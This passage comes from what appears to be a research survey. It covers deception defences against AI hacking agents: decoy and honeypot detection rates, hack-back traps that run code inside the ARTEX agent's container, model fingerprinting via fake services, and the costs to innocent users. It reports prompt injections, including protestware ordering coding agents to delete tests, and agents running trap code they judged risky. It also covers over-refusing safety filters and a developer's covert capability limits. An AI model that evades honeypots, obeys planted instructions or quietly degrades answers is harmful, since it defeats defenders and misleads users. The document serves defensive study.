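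The last column describes an agent that attacks everything it has not ruled out as a decoy. Even if it recognized 97 percent of decoys, it would set off an alarm nearly half the time, though possibly after reaching a real asset. Decoys therefore remain useful for detecting attacks after they have mostly stopped diverting them.

These figures assume that the agent judges each decoy independently. If all 20 were copies of one design, it would probably recognise either all of them or none. At 97 percent recognition, an agent that attacked everything it didn't recognise as a decoy would then have a 3 percent chance of being caught by one, instead of 46 percent.

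The example also has an unusually high proportion of decoys. *Rouxii* cites a census of about 150,000 industrial systems on the public internet, in which roughly one in five apparent devices was a honeypot or otherwise anomalous. At that lower proportion, an attacker gains less from looking for decoys.

### Skipping decoys on a limited budget

*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) tested a real version of this choice with 12 vulnerable machines and 8 honeypots. The agent used OpenAI's o3-mini and had a fixed budget for model fees. A program first probed each host and rejected the ones that behaved most like known honeypots. It then ranked the rest by how genuine they seemed, how serious their flaws were and how much the agent had already spent on them. After the agent broke into a host, another check determined whether it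 should continue.

The first check rejected four of the eight honeypots and none of the real machines. This is far below Rouxii's 97 percent, but the ranking also used the program's uncertain judgements, and its top three hosts were all real. Ranking hosts only by the seriousness of their flaws put fewer than two real machines in the top three on average, which is worse than the 2.25 expected from choosing at random. Decoys that look badly vulnerable can evidently mislead an attacker that looks only for the easiest way in.

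With a budget of $5, the agent confirmed access to an average of 3.66 real machines, compared with 3.00 when it divided the money equally and 2.33 when it chose targets at random. The agent could break into at most four. With $1, the average was 0.33 for all three methods, because breaking into anything used up most of the money.

Each average comes from only three runs. The check after a break-in separated real machines from honeypots perfectly, but Xie and colleagues had configured the two groups to differ in exactly the behaviour it measured. The check would be much less reliable if defenders configured their honeypots and real machines alike.

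### Varying the decoys

Rouxii's clues worked because thousands of people run the same few open-source honeypots. Once someone publishes a sign that identifies one of these programs, every copy is exposed until its owner updates it. *Rouxii* cites an internet survey that found 7,605 honeypots, 27 percent of which had gone at least 31 months without an update.

Kahlhofer and colleagues trace the idea that deception needs variety to 1999, when Tirenin and Faatz argued that it has to present a "continually-changing situational picture" to be effective. Variety is more urgent against AI attackers because they can compare many resources quickly. Tracebit warns that an agent can pick out old canaries that do not match the surrounding environment. The company calls offensive agents an "existential threat" to a business like its own, so it has reason both to test its decoys seriously and to publicise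 favourable results.

Language models can help vary the decoys. Tracebit's customers start from fixed templates that people have checked for safety. According to Cox, a model then chooses details such as names to suit the other resources in the account. It can also review its suggestions in a fresh session, with and without a mention of deception, to check whether they would arouse suspicion. Changing names is probably enough for a canary credential, which does nothing until someone tries it. But a fake server has to respond to every probe, so new names help little if its software still behaves recognisably.

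Using a language model to write the server's responses removes some of these fixed patterns. *Honeyval* (2026) tested fake web servers of this kind, modelled on 16 applications, against AI hacking agents. The agents recognised them far less often than honeypots with fixed rules, and interacted with them for much longer.

The instructions given to a model running a honeypot can also expose the honeypot. When Gemini 3 Flash ran the fake server, Anthropic's Claude Code recognised it in 4 percent of cases. A prompt meant to make the honeypot more convincing raised this to 44 percent, although it also made the interactions nearly twice as long. A prompt that used careful prompt injection raised it to 60 percent and made the interactions much shorter. The same injection prompt slightly lowered recognition by another agent, Gemini CLI, in tests with two other honeypot models. A defender therefore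 cannot find the best overall design by testing against a single attacker.

### Secret and announced deception

A defender can hide the existence of decoys altogether, or hide only which assets are decoys. Hiding their existence is hard to rely on, because an attacker can assume that every target contains decoys and say so in the agent's prompt. Cox expects even unsophisticated attackers to do this. Published research makes it even easier, and Tracebit expects its own findings to enter models' training data soon, which could make some agents suspicious by default.

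The details of a deception deserve more protection. Tracebit has published its context bombs so that anyone can use them, but an attacker's harness could search for the exact text and delete it before the model reads it. Canary locations are harder to keep secret when an organisation uses its own AI agents. Tracebit now sells a service that steers approved agents away from canaries so that they do not set off alarms. An intruder who took over an approved agent might use the same guidance to avoid the canaries.

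Announcing deception in general terms reveals little to an attacker who already expects it, and may discourage one who does not. The announcement also takes almost no effort, and in the Tularosa study a warning worked even without decoys. But a warning without decoys does not slow an attacker who ignores it, and it produces no alarms to inform the defender about the intrusion.

No experiment here tested a public notice written by the victim. In both Tularosa and Tracebit's benchmark, the warning came from a source the attacker had reason to trust. The closest evidence is the fake security report Tracebit planted on the target, which worked on some models but backfired with GPT-6 Astra. A general notice that decoys exist is safer than a list, because it does not point an unconvinced agent to anything valuable.

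### Whether suspicion protects real assets

An attacker's suspicion protects a real asset only if it makes the attacker leave that asset alone or reach it too late. An attacker who can accurately tell decoys from real assets does neither. Rouxii's better-informed agent mistook a real service for a honeypot once in 142 classifications, and the first check that Xie and colleagues used rejected no real machines. Agents like these lose almost nothing by being suspicious, and they save the effort they would have spent on decoys.

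Vague suspicion hinders the attacker more. In the earlier example, suppose a warning makes the agent skip 40 percent of all assets at random, real or fake. Its chance of picking a decoy first stays at 80 percent because it cannot tell real assets from decoys, but it skips two of the five real assets on average. Repeated attempts weaken this protection. If each attempt skipped a new random 40 percent, the chance that a particular asset was skipped in all ten of ten attempts would be about one in 10,000.

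A defender can try to keep an attacker's suspicion vague by making real and fake systems harder to tell apart. Cox mentions deploying decoys that look as though they might be honeypots. A defender could also give real systems some of the harmless features that attackers associate with honeypots, though these studies did not test this. An agent that relied on a published list of honeypot signs would then skip real targets, and its operator would have to choose between missing those targets and ignoring the list.

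An attacker who expects deception can check the model's answers. Some checks are easy, such as running code to see whether an answer was false. Testing a suspected canary password is riskier, because the obvious test is to use it, and using a canary sets off an alarm. An agent that avoids every doubtful password stays hidden but gives up any real ones among them. The attacker faces this dilemma even after learning that the defender uses canaries, as long as real and fake passwords look alike and someone responds to the alarms.

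## Striking back at the attacker's machine, or only identifying its model

The defences described so far act on the defender's own systems, on a model's answers or on published data. Some traps go further and run the defender's code on the attacking agent's machine. This is a form of hack-back, a term that also covers entering an attacker's machine. A defender who only wants to identify the agent's model and harness can instead build a fake service that leads the agent to reveal them.

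### ARTEX and Storm-0940

Most recent work on striking back at AI agents concerns ARTEX, the attack program that Roh and colleagues diverted into copies of web applications. Its developer published it on GitHub in July 2026 as a tool for authorised security tests. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and a planning agent divides the work among other agents, which run scanners and commands.

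In October, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) linked ARTEX to Storm-0940, its name for a hacking group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. According to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), the group has stolen data since 2021, often by trying common passwords on many accounts. By September 2026, the group was using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations.

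Storm-0940 also took over several identities belonging to cloud applications made by ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. It used them to try to enter the Microsoft 365 accounts of ConnectWise's customers. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Microsoft's figures of more than 2,250 customer organisations and 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that most of the group's targeting failed, but several intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

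The developer took ARTEX off GitHub on 8 October, too late to stop it spreading. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) describes a search that found 8,427 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. About 90% of them first appeared after the removal. The search counted network addresses, so one operator may account for several panels, and some operators may be legitimate testers.

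### How a trap becomes a counterattack

An attacking agent constantly copies its target's source code, opens its backups and installs small programs that its services seem to require. It often does this on the machine that runs its harness, because its tools are there. If the defender has put code in one of these items and the agent runs it there, the defender's code runs on the operator's machine without the defender having to find that machine or break into it.

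How much this exposes depends on what else the operator keeps there. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes version 0.3.15, the one researchers tested. Its control software, agents and all their commands share one container, a sealed-off environment on a computer, and have full administrator rights inside it. The container also holds the operator's key to the AI model, the database passwords and the key that signs console sessions. An operator who gave each task its own disposable container, with no secrets in it, would lose much less.

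Defenders used this kind of trap on people before AI agents existed. In 2012, the Georgian government's computer emergency team reported that it had let an intruder steal a booby-trapped archive that appeared to hold an agreement between Georgia and NATO. The intruder opened it, and the team filmed him through his own webcam.

Mantis and CHeaT both have modes for counterattacking AI agents. *Say Shibboleth* mentions another system, BlackSea, which hides code in files on a honeypot and collects intelligence from the attacker's machine once the code runs there. The paper adds that such methods are not generally applicable because they can count as hack-back.

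### ArtexPot and related tests

The security company NebuSec published *ArtexPot* on 28 November 2026 and describes it as "Honeypots that hack the hacking agent back". It consists of seven fake web services. Each offers something an attacker wants, such as working credentials, and an agent that handles it in the usual way runs NebuSec's code.

NebuSec tested six of the services on an unmodified copy of ARTEX, using DeepSeek and GPT-5.6. It ran each model three times on each service, in a fresh container each time. A run counted as a success only if the code connected back to NebuSec and completed four further tasks inside the container. Of the 36 runs, 33 succeeded, usually in less than three minutes and once in 27 seconds. NebuSec then used what it had learned to build the seventh service, which succeeded in all eight of its runs.

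None of the successful traps contained an order to the model. According to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026), NebuSec also planted eight direct prompt injections, and the agent downloaded seven and obeyed none. In three of the seven services, NebuSec says, the agent identified running the code as risky but ran it because the credentials offered were real. Honeyquest found a similar gap between recognising a trap and avoiding it, but in answers to a questionnaire rather than in a working agent.

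Two other groups reached similar results. The Hacker News reports that Baldur Security, a Danish company, got its code into an ARTEX container using the model GLM-5.3. The agent initially refused to run a script from the internet, judging it unsafe, but later ran one when misleading error messages made this look like ordinary troubleshooting. Baldur documented only one run.

In the other test, a researcher at a16z Crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, put a program in front of a target in an isolated laboratory and presented running it as a step towards getting in. Basis Desk's *a16z Crypto Traps AI Hacking Agents With Malicious Code* (2026) reports about 100 trials with DeepSeek and GLM models. The agents ran the program less than 10 percent of the time when its contents were readable and nearly every time when they were hard to read. The researcher attributes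 this to training that rewards models for finishing a task. The results also suggest that the agents are cautious when they can see the danger but do not treat an unreadable program as dangerous in itself.

These figures come from laboratory tests of traps that the researchers designed around known weaknesses. NebuSec also tested its two models on different tasks, so its total can't be used to compare them. Neither NebuSec nor Baldur showed an escape from the container to the host computer.

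There is less evidence from real attacks. NebuSec reports that a public version of its honeypot caught live attackers. But Xcelcor's *ArtexPot hacks back the ARTEX AI tool* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, questions how much of that activity was internal testing. The alliance also cites a report that one copy of ARTEX already has a feature for spotting honeypots.

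### Whose machine the code reaches

A victim who strikes back usually starts from the network address the attack came from, which often belongs to a relay such as a hijacked home router. On 5 December, the FBI published 102 addresses linked to AI-assisted attacks and advised companies to check them against their own logs before blocking them, because cloud providers reassign addresses to new customers. Blocking the wrong address is easy to undo, unlike a counterattack on the wrong machine.

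Traps like ArtexPot avoid part of this problem. The agent carries the code past any relays to the place where it runs its tools, so the defender can be fairly sure of reaching the attacking software. But the defender may still not know who owns the machine. Xcelcor reports that the Cloud Security Alliance warns that an ARTEX container might belong to an innocent hosting customer, a hacked intermediary, or a security firm that someone else has legally hired. A firm testing one company could stray into another company's trap, and it would lose keys that protect its clients.

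Attacks can pass through innocent organisations. Storm-0940, for example, used ConnectWise's own application identities in its intrusion, so a customer who traced the sign-ins would first have reached a supplier it trusted.

The operator may also have meant no harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, which had not told them to attack anyone. If Hugging Face had used hack-back traps, its code might have run inside OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face could not have known whether it was striking a criminal, a government or a company that had lost control of a test.

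### Escalation

The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argue in *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015) that the internet makes deception easy for both attackers and defenders, though many people believed it favoured attackers. An intruder gets in by making a person or a computer accept something false, and risks losing access once someone notices. Against a complex target, the intruder therefore has to hold back for fear of failure or retaliation. The defender can increase that fear with ruses that confuse or catch intruders.

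Their argument supports decoys more than it supports hack-back. An intruder who steals a worthless plan, or who no longer trusts what they have stolen, is worse off even if the defender never leaves their own network. AI agents also weaken the restraint the theory depends on, because an operator who can easily start another agent has less to fear from discovery. A group that makes 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute is making little effort to stay hidden.

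The target of a counterattack may misread its purpose. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan argues that states enter each other's networks partly to defend themselves, but that the targeted state cannot easily distinguish this from preparation for an attack. ArtexPot has the same problem on a smaller scale. NebuSec designed its public honeypot to collect basic information and disconnect, but an operator who finds unknown code running on a machine that holds their passwords cannot be sure it did only that.

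Other scholars expect less escalation. In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation because they take long to prepare and have limited, uncertain effects. This is a good reason to doubt that a trap in a company's network would start a war. It is less reassuring about smaller exchanges between automated systems, because software can cut much of the preparation time.

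NebuSec's fastest run took 27 seconds, too little time for anyone to ask who the operator was. A company that installs such a trap effectively decides to strike before it knows whom it will hit. Suppose the code lands on the server of an innocent hosting customer who has a similar defence. The customer's software detects an intrusion, traces it to the first company and responds. Each company then has a log showing that the other attacked it, although neither meant to attack the other. Every step in this hypothetical sequence could happen without a person's approval.

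If the operator is a state, the company also faces an opponent with far greater resources. David notes that Microsoft has named two state-sponsored groups, Storm-0940 and Salt Typhoon, as users of ARTEX. A company that takes such a group's keys invites retaliation, and the group's government may assume that the company was acting for its own government.

### The law on hack-back

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally enter a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Sending code with the intent to cause unauthorised damage is a separate offence. The act exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies. It has no exception for victims who strike back, as the Cloud Security Alliance pointed out in its comments on ArtexPot.

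Congress made a similar distinction in 2015, when it authorised companies to use "defensive measures" on their own systems and on those of others who consent. It excluded measures that give unauthorised access to anyone else's system or substantially harm it. A canary, a fake server or a copy of an application on the defender's own machines can satisfy that rule, but code that searches an attacker's container for keys would be very hard to fit within it.

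Nobody treats opening a criminal's email attachment as permission for what the code in it does, even though the victim runs the code. The same reasoning weakens a defender's argument that the agent took the code and ran it without being forced to. It is uncertain how a court would treat a trap aimed at an intruder, and the answer might depend on whether the code only reported its location or took something.

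British law is at least as strict. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function in order to gain access that one knows to be unauthorised. That wording does not require the defender to connect to the attacker's machine personally. The act also makes it an offence to impair a computer without authority, and it too has no exception for victims. A defender whose code runs on a server in another country may have to comply with both countries' laws. NebuSec releases ArtexPot for research and authorised use only and warns that hacking back without authorisation is illegal in many countries.

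In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed a law allowing the police and the armed forces to access and disable servers used in serious cyberattacks, normally with prior approval from an independent body. The powers belong to the state, so a Japanese company still cannot use them itself.

In August 2025 an American congressman, David Schweikert, introduced a bill that would revive letters of marque, the licences governments once gave to private ships to attack their enemies. The bill would let the president issue them to private parties for use against foreign cybercriminals. Like Japan's law, it would leave the choice of target to a government, at least formally.

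### The case for allowing it

The fullest American attempt to legalise hack-back was the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act. Members of Congress introduced it in 2017 and again in 2019, but it did not pass. It would have given victims a defence against criminal charges if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, interrupt an ongoing attack or monitor the attacker's methods. They would have had to notify the FBI first and could not have destroyed other people's data. An innocent computer owner could still have sued them.

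Supporters argued that the police can pursue only a small share of computer crime, so most attackers run little risk. Large companies often have the skills to trace an intruder, and they see the attack while it is happening. Supporters said the current law keeps victims from responding and does nothing to restrain a criminal abroad.

ARTEX strengthens this argument. Removing the original project did not stop its spread, and an operator who can gain privileged access within three hours may finish before the police start an investigation. A container full of an operator's credentials could also help to identify other victims in time to warn them, but a defender who only blocks the connection gets none of that information.

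But a defender can stop the attack without striking back. Roh and colleagues used isolated copies that kept ARTEX's working attacks on the defender's machines, where the defender could study them. The advantage of striking back may be brief, since operators can protect themselves with disposable containers. Skilled state groups would probably do so first. The traps would then mostly catch careless criminals, along with any legitimate testers who had not changed the default settings.

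The need to help other victims is a better argument for giving the police faster powers than for a general licence to strike back. An officer with legal authority can check who owns a server and ask its host for the contents, which isn't possible when a trap fires automatically.

### Making an agent reveal its model

*Say Shibboleth* proposes a milder defense than Mantis, though Pasquini led the work on both. It introduces fake services that give an agent something valuable only after the agent supplies information that helps identify it. The title comes from a biblical story in which soldiers identified their enemies by how they pronounced a word.

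In one example, a fake Model Context Protocol server offers credentials for a set of substations. To connect, the agent has to state which model it uses. It must then write several change records, the short notes companies keep about changes to their systems. Each record must be different and at least 80 characters long. These requirements look like ordinary office rules, so the server doesn't need prompt injection, which the researchers found unreliable against leading models and likely to expose the honeypot.

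Across three such services, agents gave at least one false name in 32 percent of runs. An agent running Grok 4.6 tried to connect 123 times and gave 41 different names, written in 69 ways. Most false names are placeholders or refer to retired models, such as GPT-4o, and agents almost never name another current model. The researchers therefore discard known placeholders and retired names and accept the first valid name that remains. This method was right in 89 percent of runs, compared with 76 percent for accepting the first name given.

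If no usable name remains, software compares the agent's writing with samples from known models. It converts each text x into a list of numbers, φ(x), which records how often short sequences of two to five characters occur and gives more weight to unusual ones. The average over all n texts from a run is its fingerprint:

f = [φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)] ÷ n

Each known model m has a template Tₘ, the average fingerprint of earlier runs with that model. If μ is the average over all the earlier runs, the software chooses the model with the largest value of

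cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ)

The cosine is 1 when two lists differ from the average in the same way. Subtracting μ removes what the models have in common, such as the words that any change record needs, and leaves their differences in style. To add a model, a defender records a few runs with it and computes its template.

Harnesses have much less influence on writing style, so the researchers identify them by how they handle commands and results.

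| How harnesses differ | What the fake service can observe |
|---|---|
| Some mask passwords and keys before the model reads them | Whether a planted credential comes back whole, shortened or not at all |
| They stop slow commands after different times | When the agent abandons a request that the service leaves unanswered |
| Some run several tool calls at once, others one by one | Whether requests overlap |

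Hermes Agent, for example, masks the middle of a key, while Claude Code leaves it unchanged. The software starts with every known harness and, after each observation, eliminates those that do not fit.

Combining names and writing style identified the correct model among 15 candidates about 90 percent of the time on average, compared with 7 percent for random guessing. In a separate experiment, the rules for identifying harnesses were right in 92 percent of runs, which is less remarkable because there were only four candidates and random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

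The researchers also told six models to give a false name. The writing still helped to identify the models, although the names no longer did. An operator who expects such a service could have a second model write the text, and the defender might then identify the wrong model.

### What the defender can do with the answer

Knowing which model an attacker uses helps a defender choose the next trap, because a refusal trigger or honeypot prompt that works on one agent can fail on another. The defender can also test their own systems against the attacker's combination of model and harness, and track it across attacks.

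If the model is available only through its developer, the victim can report the time and pattern of the attack to the developer. The developer can then search its records for matching activity and close the account, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. This does not work if the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine, because there is no account to close.

The model's name would be a poor basis for striking back because it reveals little about who is behind an attack. Basis Desk reports that attackers commonly run ARTEX with DeepSeek's Flash models, so criminals, state groups and legitimate testers could all be using the same model.

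Even identifying the model needs care when that model is rare. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 attacks use a certain model, and the software is right 90 percent of the time for every model. It would correctly identify 90 of the 100 but mislabel 990 of the other 9,900. If those errors were spread evenly over the 14 wrong answers, about 71 would go to the rare model, so only 56 percent of the attacks attributed to that model would have used it. A defender should therefore look for a second sign, such as a matching entry in the developer's own records, before accusing a developer's customer.

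## Harm to people and programs that are not attackers

Any filter or trap for AI misuse will sometimes catch harmless people and programs. A refusal wastes their time and may prevent some useful work. A deception can also leave them with false information, which they may act on.

### Mistaken refusal and mistaken deception

The Understanding AI newsletter article *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a mistaken refusal that did almost no damage. The day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the writer asked it "What is protein?" A safety filter flagged the question, and the service switched to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells users when this happens, so anyone who wanted a better answer knew to look elsewhere. If the filter had triggered misdirection instead, a student could have received a plausible false answer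 and had no reason to check it.

Users complain when they are wrongly refused, which shows the developer where its filter is wrong. Deceived users mostly don't know they have anything to complain about, so a deceptive defence can seem more accurate than it is.

Developers set their filters knowing that a mistaken refusal does little harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" against missing a dangerous one. For biology, this margin meant that the model launched with almost all questions blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An August update cut these blocks by about 85 percent in the company's tests, mainly by letting through everyday questions about symptoms and lab results and more of health professionals' clinical questions.

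If Anthropic had used the original filter to trigger false answers, many patients and doctors would have been misinformed. A filter designed to trigger refusals therefore can't simply be reused to trigger deception.

### Hidden limits on researchers

The best-documented case of a developer misleading legitimate users also involves Fable 5. At launch, the model secretly gave weaker answers to requests that seemed to be about building frontier language models, such as designing the software for training them. The original system card, which Willison (2026) quotes, listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, shifting the model's internal activity, and adding a small set of retrained weights. This is deception in the sense used here, even if the answers contained nothing false, because users would have assumed they were seeing the model's best work.

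In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust any disappointing answer. Some critics also worried that academic researchers would unknowingly benchmark the weakened model and publish wrong results about the real one. Goldman quotes many people who opposed the policy but nobody who reported a spoiled experiment.

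Anthropic apologised the day after the release and made the limits visible. Flagged requests now go to a less capable Claude model with a notice, while programs that use the model directly receive a refusal and the reason for it. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said it had hidden the limits so that they could be narrower, with "very few false positives", because a visible safeguard has to be robust against users probing it for gaps.

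Catching fewer harmless requests is an advantage of deception, and Anthropic warned that visible limits might catch more of them. But secrecy makes each mistake more harmful, and outsiders could not check how many there were.

OpenAI misled some programmers, apparently without meaning to. In February 2026, its coding product Codex began using an older model for requests that looked like hacking. A forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes the company as saying it still planned to add notices to all versions of the product. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying user says they noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different, then found the older model's name in its logs. Codex now displays a notice.

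### The base-rate problem

Attackers are rare among a model's users, so even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 requests are malicious, and a detector catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It flags 9.5 malicious requests on average and about 100 harmless ones (0.001 × 99,990). If the defender answers every flagged request deceptively, about 91 percent of the deceptive answers go to harmless requests (100 ÷ 109.5).

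There are about 10.5 innocent people for each attacker, so deceiving is better than refusing only if the extra benefit of deceiving one attacker is more than 10.5 times the extra harm of deceiving one innocent person.

Stefan Axelsson described this problem for intrusion alarms in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that security researchers still underestimate it. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a malicious-command detector that, because of this problem, produced far more false alarms than its developers expected.

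A defender can improve the odds by refusing at the first flag and deceiving only after a second sign of misuse. If that sign appears for a fraction c of the attackers already flagged and a fraction r of the innocent people already flagged, the innocent share of those deceived is

100r ÷ (100r + 9.5c)

| What triggers the deception | Attackers deceived | Innocent people deceived | Innocent share |
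|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 9.5 | 100 | 91% |
| A second flag, if the detector's errors are unrelated (c = 0.95, r = 0.001) | 9.0 | 0.1 | 1% |
| A second flag, if the same people tend to be flagged again (c = 0.95, r = 0.3) | 9.0 | 30 | 77% |
| Use of a canary (c = 0.5, r = 0.01) | 4.8 | 1 | 17% |

The third row is more realistic than the second, because a toxicologist whose first question looks suspicious will probably ask another like it. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) describes dozens of reports of OpenAI's filter flagging ordinary programming work. Repeated flags can lead OpenAI to move a user's whole account to the weaker model. Someone who writes security software may be flagged repeatedly only because of their job.

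A canary is better corroboration because a different kind of mistake sets it off. In this example, it keeps 99 of the 100 innocent people from being deceived, but half of the flagged attackers are refused instead of deceived.

### Honest agents that read the bait

The canary's advantage shrinks if the innocent user is an AI agent. Ghifiardi ran three tests in which a language model controlled the legitimate agent. One agent used the canary despite having a valid key, one saw the canary and left it alone, and one ran out of time. Three runs are too few to estimate the rate, but they give little support for the 1 percent assumed in the table.

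Planted instructions can do more damage than a canary, because they may cause an innocent user's agent to harm that user. On 25 May 2026, Johannes Link, who maintains a free Java testing library called jqwik, released a version that printed an order for AI coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. According to Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026), control codes hid the line from people at a terminal, but any program that captured the raw output could read it. Link's order went to everyone who installed the update, whereas Mantis sends its hidden instructions only after a break-in.

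Link considers generative AI unethical and planted the text as a protest, not as a defence against attackers. The case still shows how planted text can reach ordinary users. According to *Protestware for coding agents* (2026), one user found the text in an automatic update two days after the release. The release notes had strongly discouraged using the new version with coding agents, but such warnings are easy to miss when updates are automatic. Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection* mentions a programmer whose copy of Claude Code flagged the instruction. The damage seems to have been limited.

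As attackers move to newer models that resist planted instructions better, these instructions may mostly affect honest people with older agents. SecurityWeek's *When Information Becomes the Attack Surface* cites tests by NIST, the US standards agency, in which planted instructions succeeded 57 percent of the time on average across five tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 resisted them better than any earlier model on an outside benchmark.

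Refusal triggers have a similar problem. A defender can pick a forbidden topic that doesn't stop its own agents, but it can't ensure that the topic won't stop a customer's or auditor's agent that reads the text.

### Search engines and screen readers

Tarpits for AI crawlers can also trap the crawlers that search engines use to find pages. In *Nepenthes*, heise quotes the developer of the tarpit of that name as saying it will "eat just about anything" that gets in, and warns that a site using it will probably disappear from search results. The United Nations University (UNU) says tarpits can also strain the site owner's server and waste energy.

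Silvers (2026), in *Feeding the Crawlers*, measured which visitors enter such a maze. Silvers built a website for a fictitious company, with a practically endless supply of pages, and did nothing to slow or block visitors. The site served a billion requests in five months. Most came from AI companies, including 248 million from Alibaba and 151 million from OpenAI's GPTBot, but Apple's crawler also made about 30 million and Google's mobile crawler 5.5 million.

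Alibaba's crawler, the largest of those that hid their identity, identified itself as a Chrome browser arriving from a Google search, while Apple's and Google's used their real names. A site that selected crawlers to trap by name would therefore catch Apple's and Google's but miss Alibaba's. Cloudflare reduces this risk by showing its maze only to visitors that behave suspiciously and exempting crawlers whose identity it has verified. A small archive or university project has less protection if nobody has verified its crawler.

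Cloudflare also hides the maze's links from human visitors. Screen readers, which read pages aloud for blind visitors, can still announce these links if they are only hidden visually. Cloudflare's announcement does not mention screen readers. A blind visitor who followed several of the links would find irrelevant text and might end up on Cloudflare's list of bots.

### Authorised testers and other bystanders

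Decoys can spoil the results of security testers hired to find an organisation's real weaknesses. In the tests described in *Rouxii*, two existing AI attack programs mistook a genuine login service for a honeypot in about 19 percent of their verdicts. One of them, PentestGPT, gave no verdict on 43 of 144 occasions. A tester who trusted such a program could skip a vulnerable server and falsely reassure the client. A tester's agent may also report a planted weakness as real.

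The client can avoid both problems by giving the testers a list of decoys, but then the exercise no longer shows whether the decoys would catch an intruder. As a compromise, the client can give the list to one person who checks the report before the client acts on it. Traps that run code on the visitor's machine are more dangerous to testers, and this check can't prevent that harm because the code will already have run.

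Attackers can also use a honeypot to harm someone else. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention a case described by the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which attackers fed the web domains of legitimate security firms into research honeypots. Other organisations then blocked those domains. The firms had never touched a decoy, so placing the decoys more carefully would not have protected them.

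### False text in public sources

A false answer or document can mislead people long after the attack it was meant to stop. In early 2024, a Swedish team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented an eye condition called bixonimania to test whether chatbots would treat it as real. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* reports that the team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed), with a lead author whose invented name translates as "lying loser".

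Jokes like this did not stop the claim from spreading. According to Futurism, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity all described the disease as real, while ChatGPT called it probably made up and then changed its answer a few days later. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* adds that three researchers in India cited the preprints as genuine in a medical journal, which later retracted their paper. The preprint server has also removed the originals, but that doesn't remove them from models already trained on them.

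Bixonimania was an experiment, but some people publish false research as a defence. Silvers mentions the *Journal of Astrological Big Data Ecology*, a collection of invented scholarly articles meant to poison training data and search results. The journal's title will warn most human readers, but a chatbot may repeat one of its claims without mentioning the title.

Models can also add to a falsehood. Researchers at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York gave chatbots fictional patient cases, each containing one invented medical term. The chatbots often repeated the term and explained it confidently, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. A one-line warning in the prompt greatly reduced this, but the person asking has to know to add one.

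Misleading answers could spread if an innocent user copied one into a report or a public forum. The developer whose model wrote the false text might recognise it and keep it out of later training, but other developers could not.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The usual advice is to put bait where honest users have no reason to go. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect almost no false positives from such decoys, and suggest placing them where an organisation's own agents don't have permission to work. This placement protects honest agents but also makes attackers less likely to find the bait, as in Ghifiardi's first study.

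A short, narrow response limits the damage when placement fails. Ghifiardi's gateway shut out one client for 15 minutes, which a legitimate business could usually survive. An attacker can also wait out the 15 minutes, so someone has to use that time to investigate.

Defenders can also choose decoy content that will not injure anyone who follows it. Cloudflare filled its maze with true but irrelevant science, which does less damage than false content to a model that trains on it. A false chemical procedure is harder to make safe, because a changed ingredient or temperature could produce something more dangerous than the original. Obviously useless content avoids this risk, but attackers will spot it sooner.

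Keeping records lets a defender find out later whom it deceived and what it told them. Ghifiardi's test system did not save its records permanently, as a real service would need to do to investigate complaints. But a full record of suspicious conversations contains the private questions of many innocent people.

Human review can prevent some mistakes. OpenAI advises developers of security agents to pause ambiguous or high-risk actions until a person approves them, and to block those actions if no reviewer is available. A defender could likewise refuse suspicious requests until a reviewer had approved a deception. This would be expensive for a popular model. At the rates in the earlier example, a service with 100 million requests a day would flag about 109,500. If each review took five minutes, the service would need more than 1,100 full-time reviewers.

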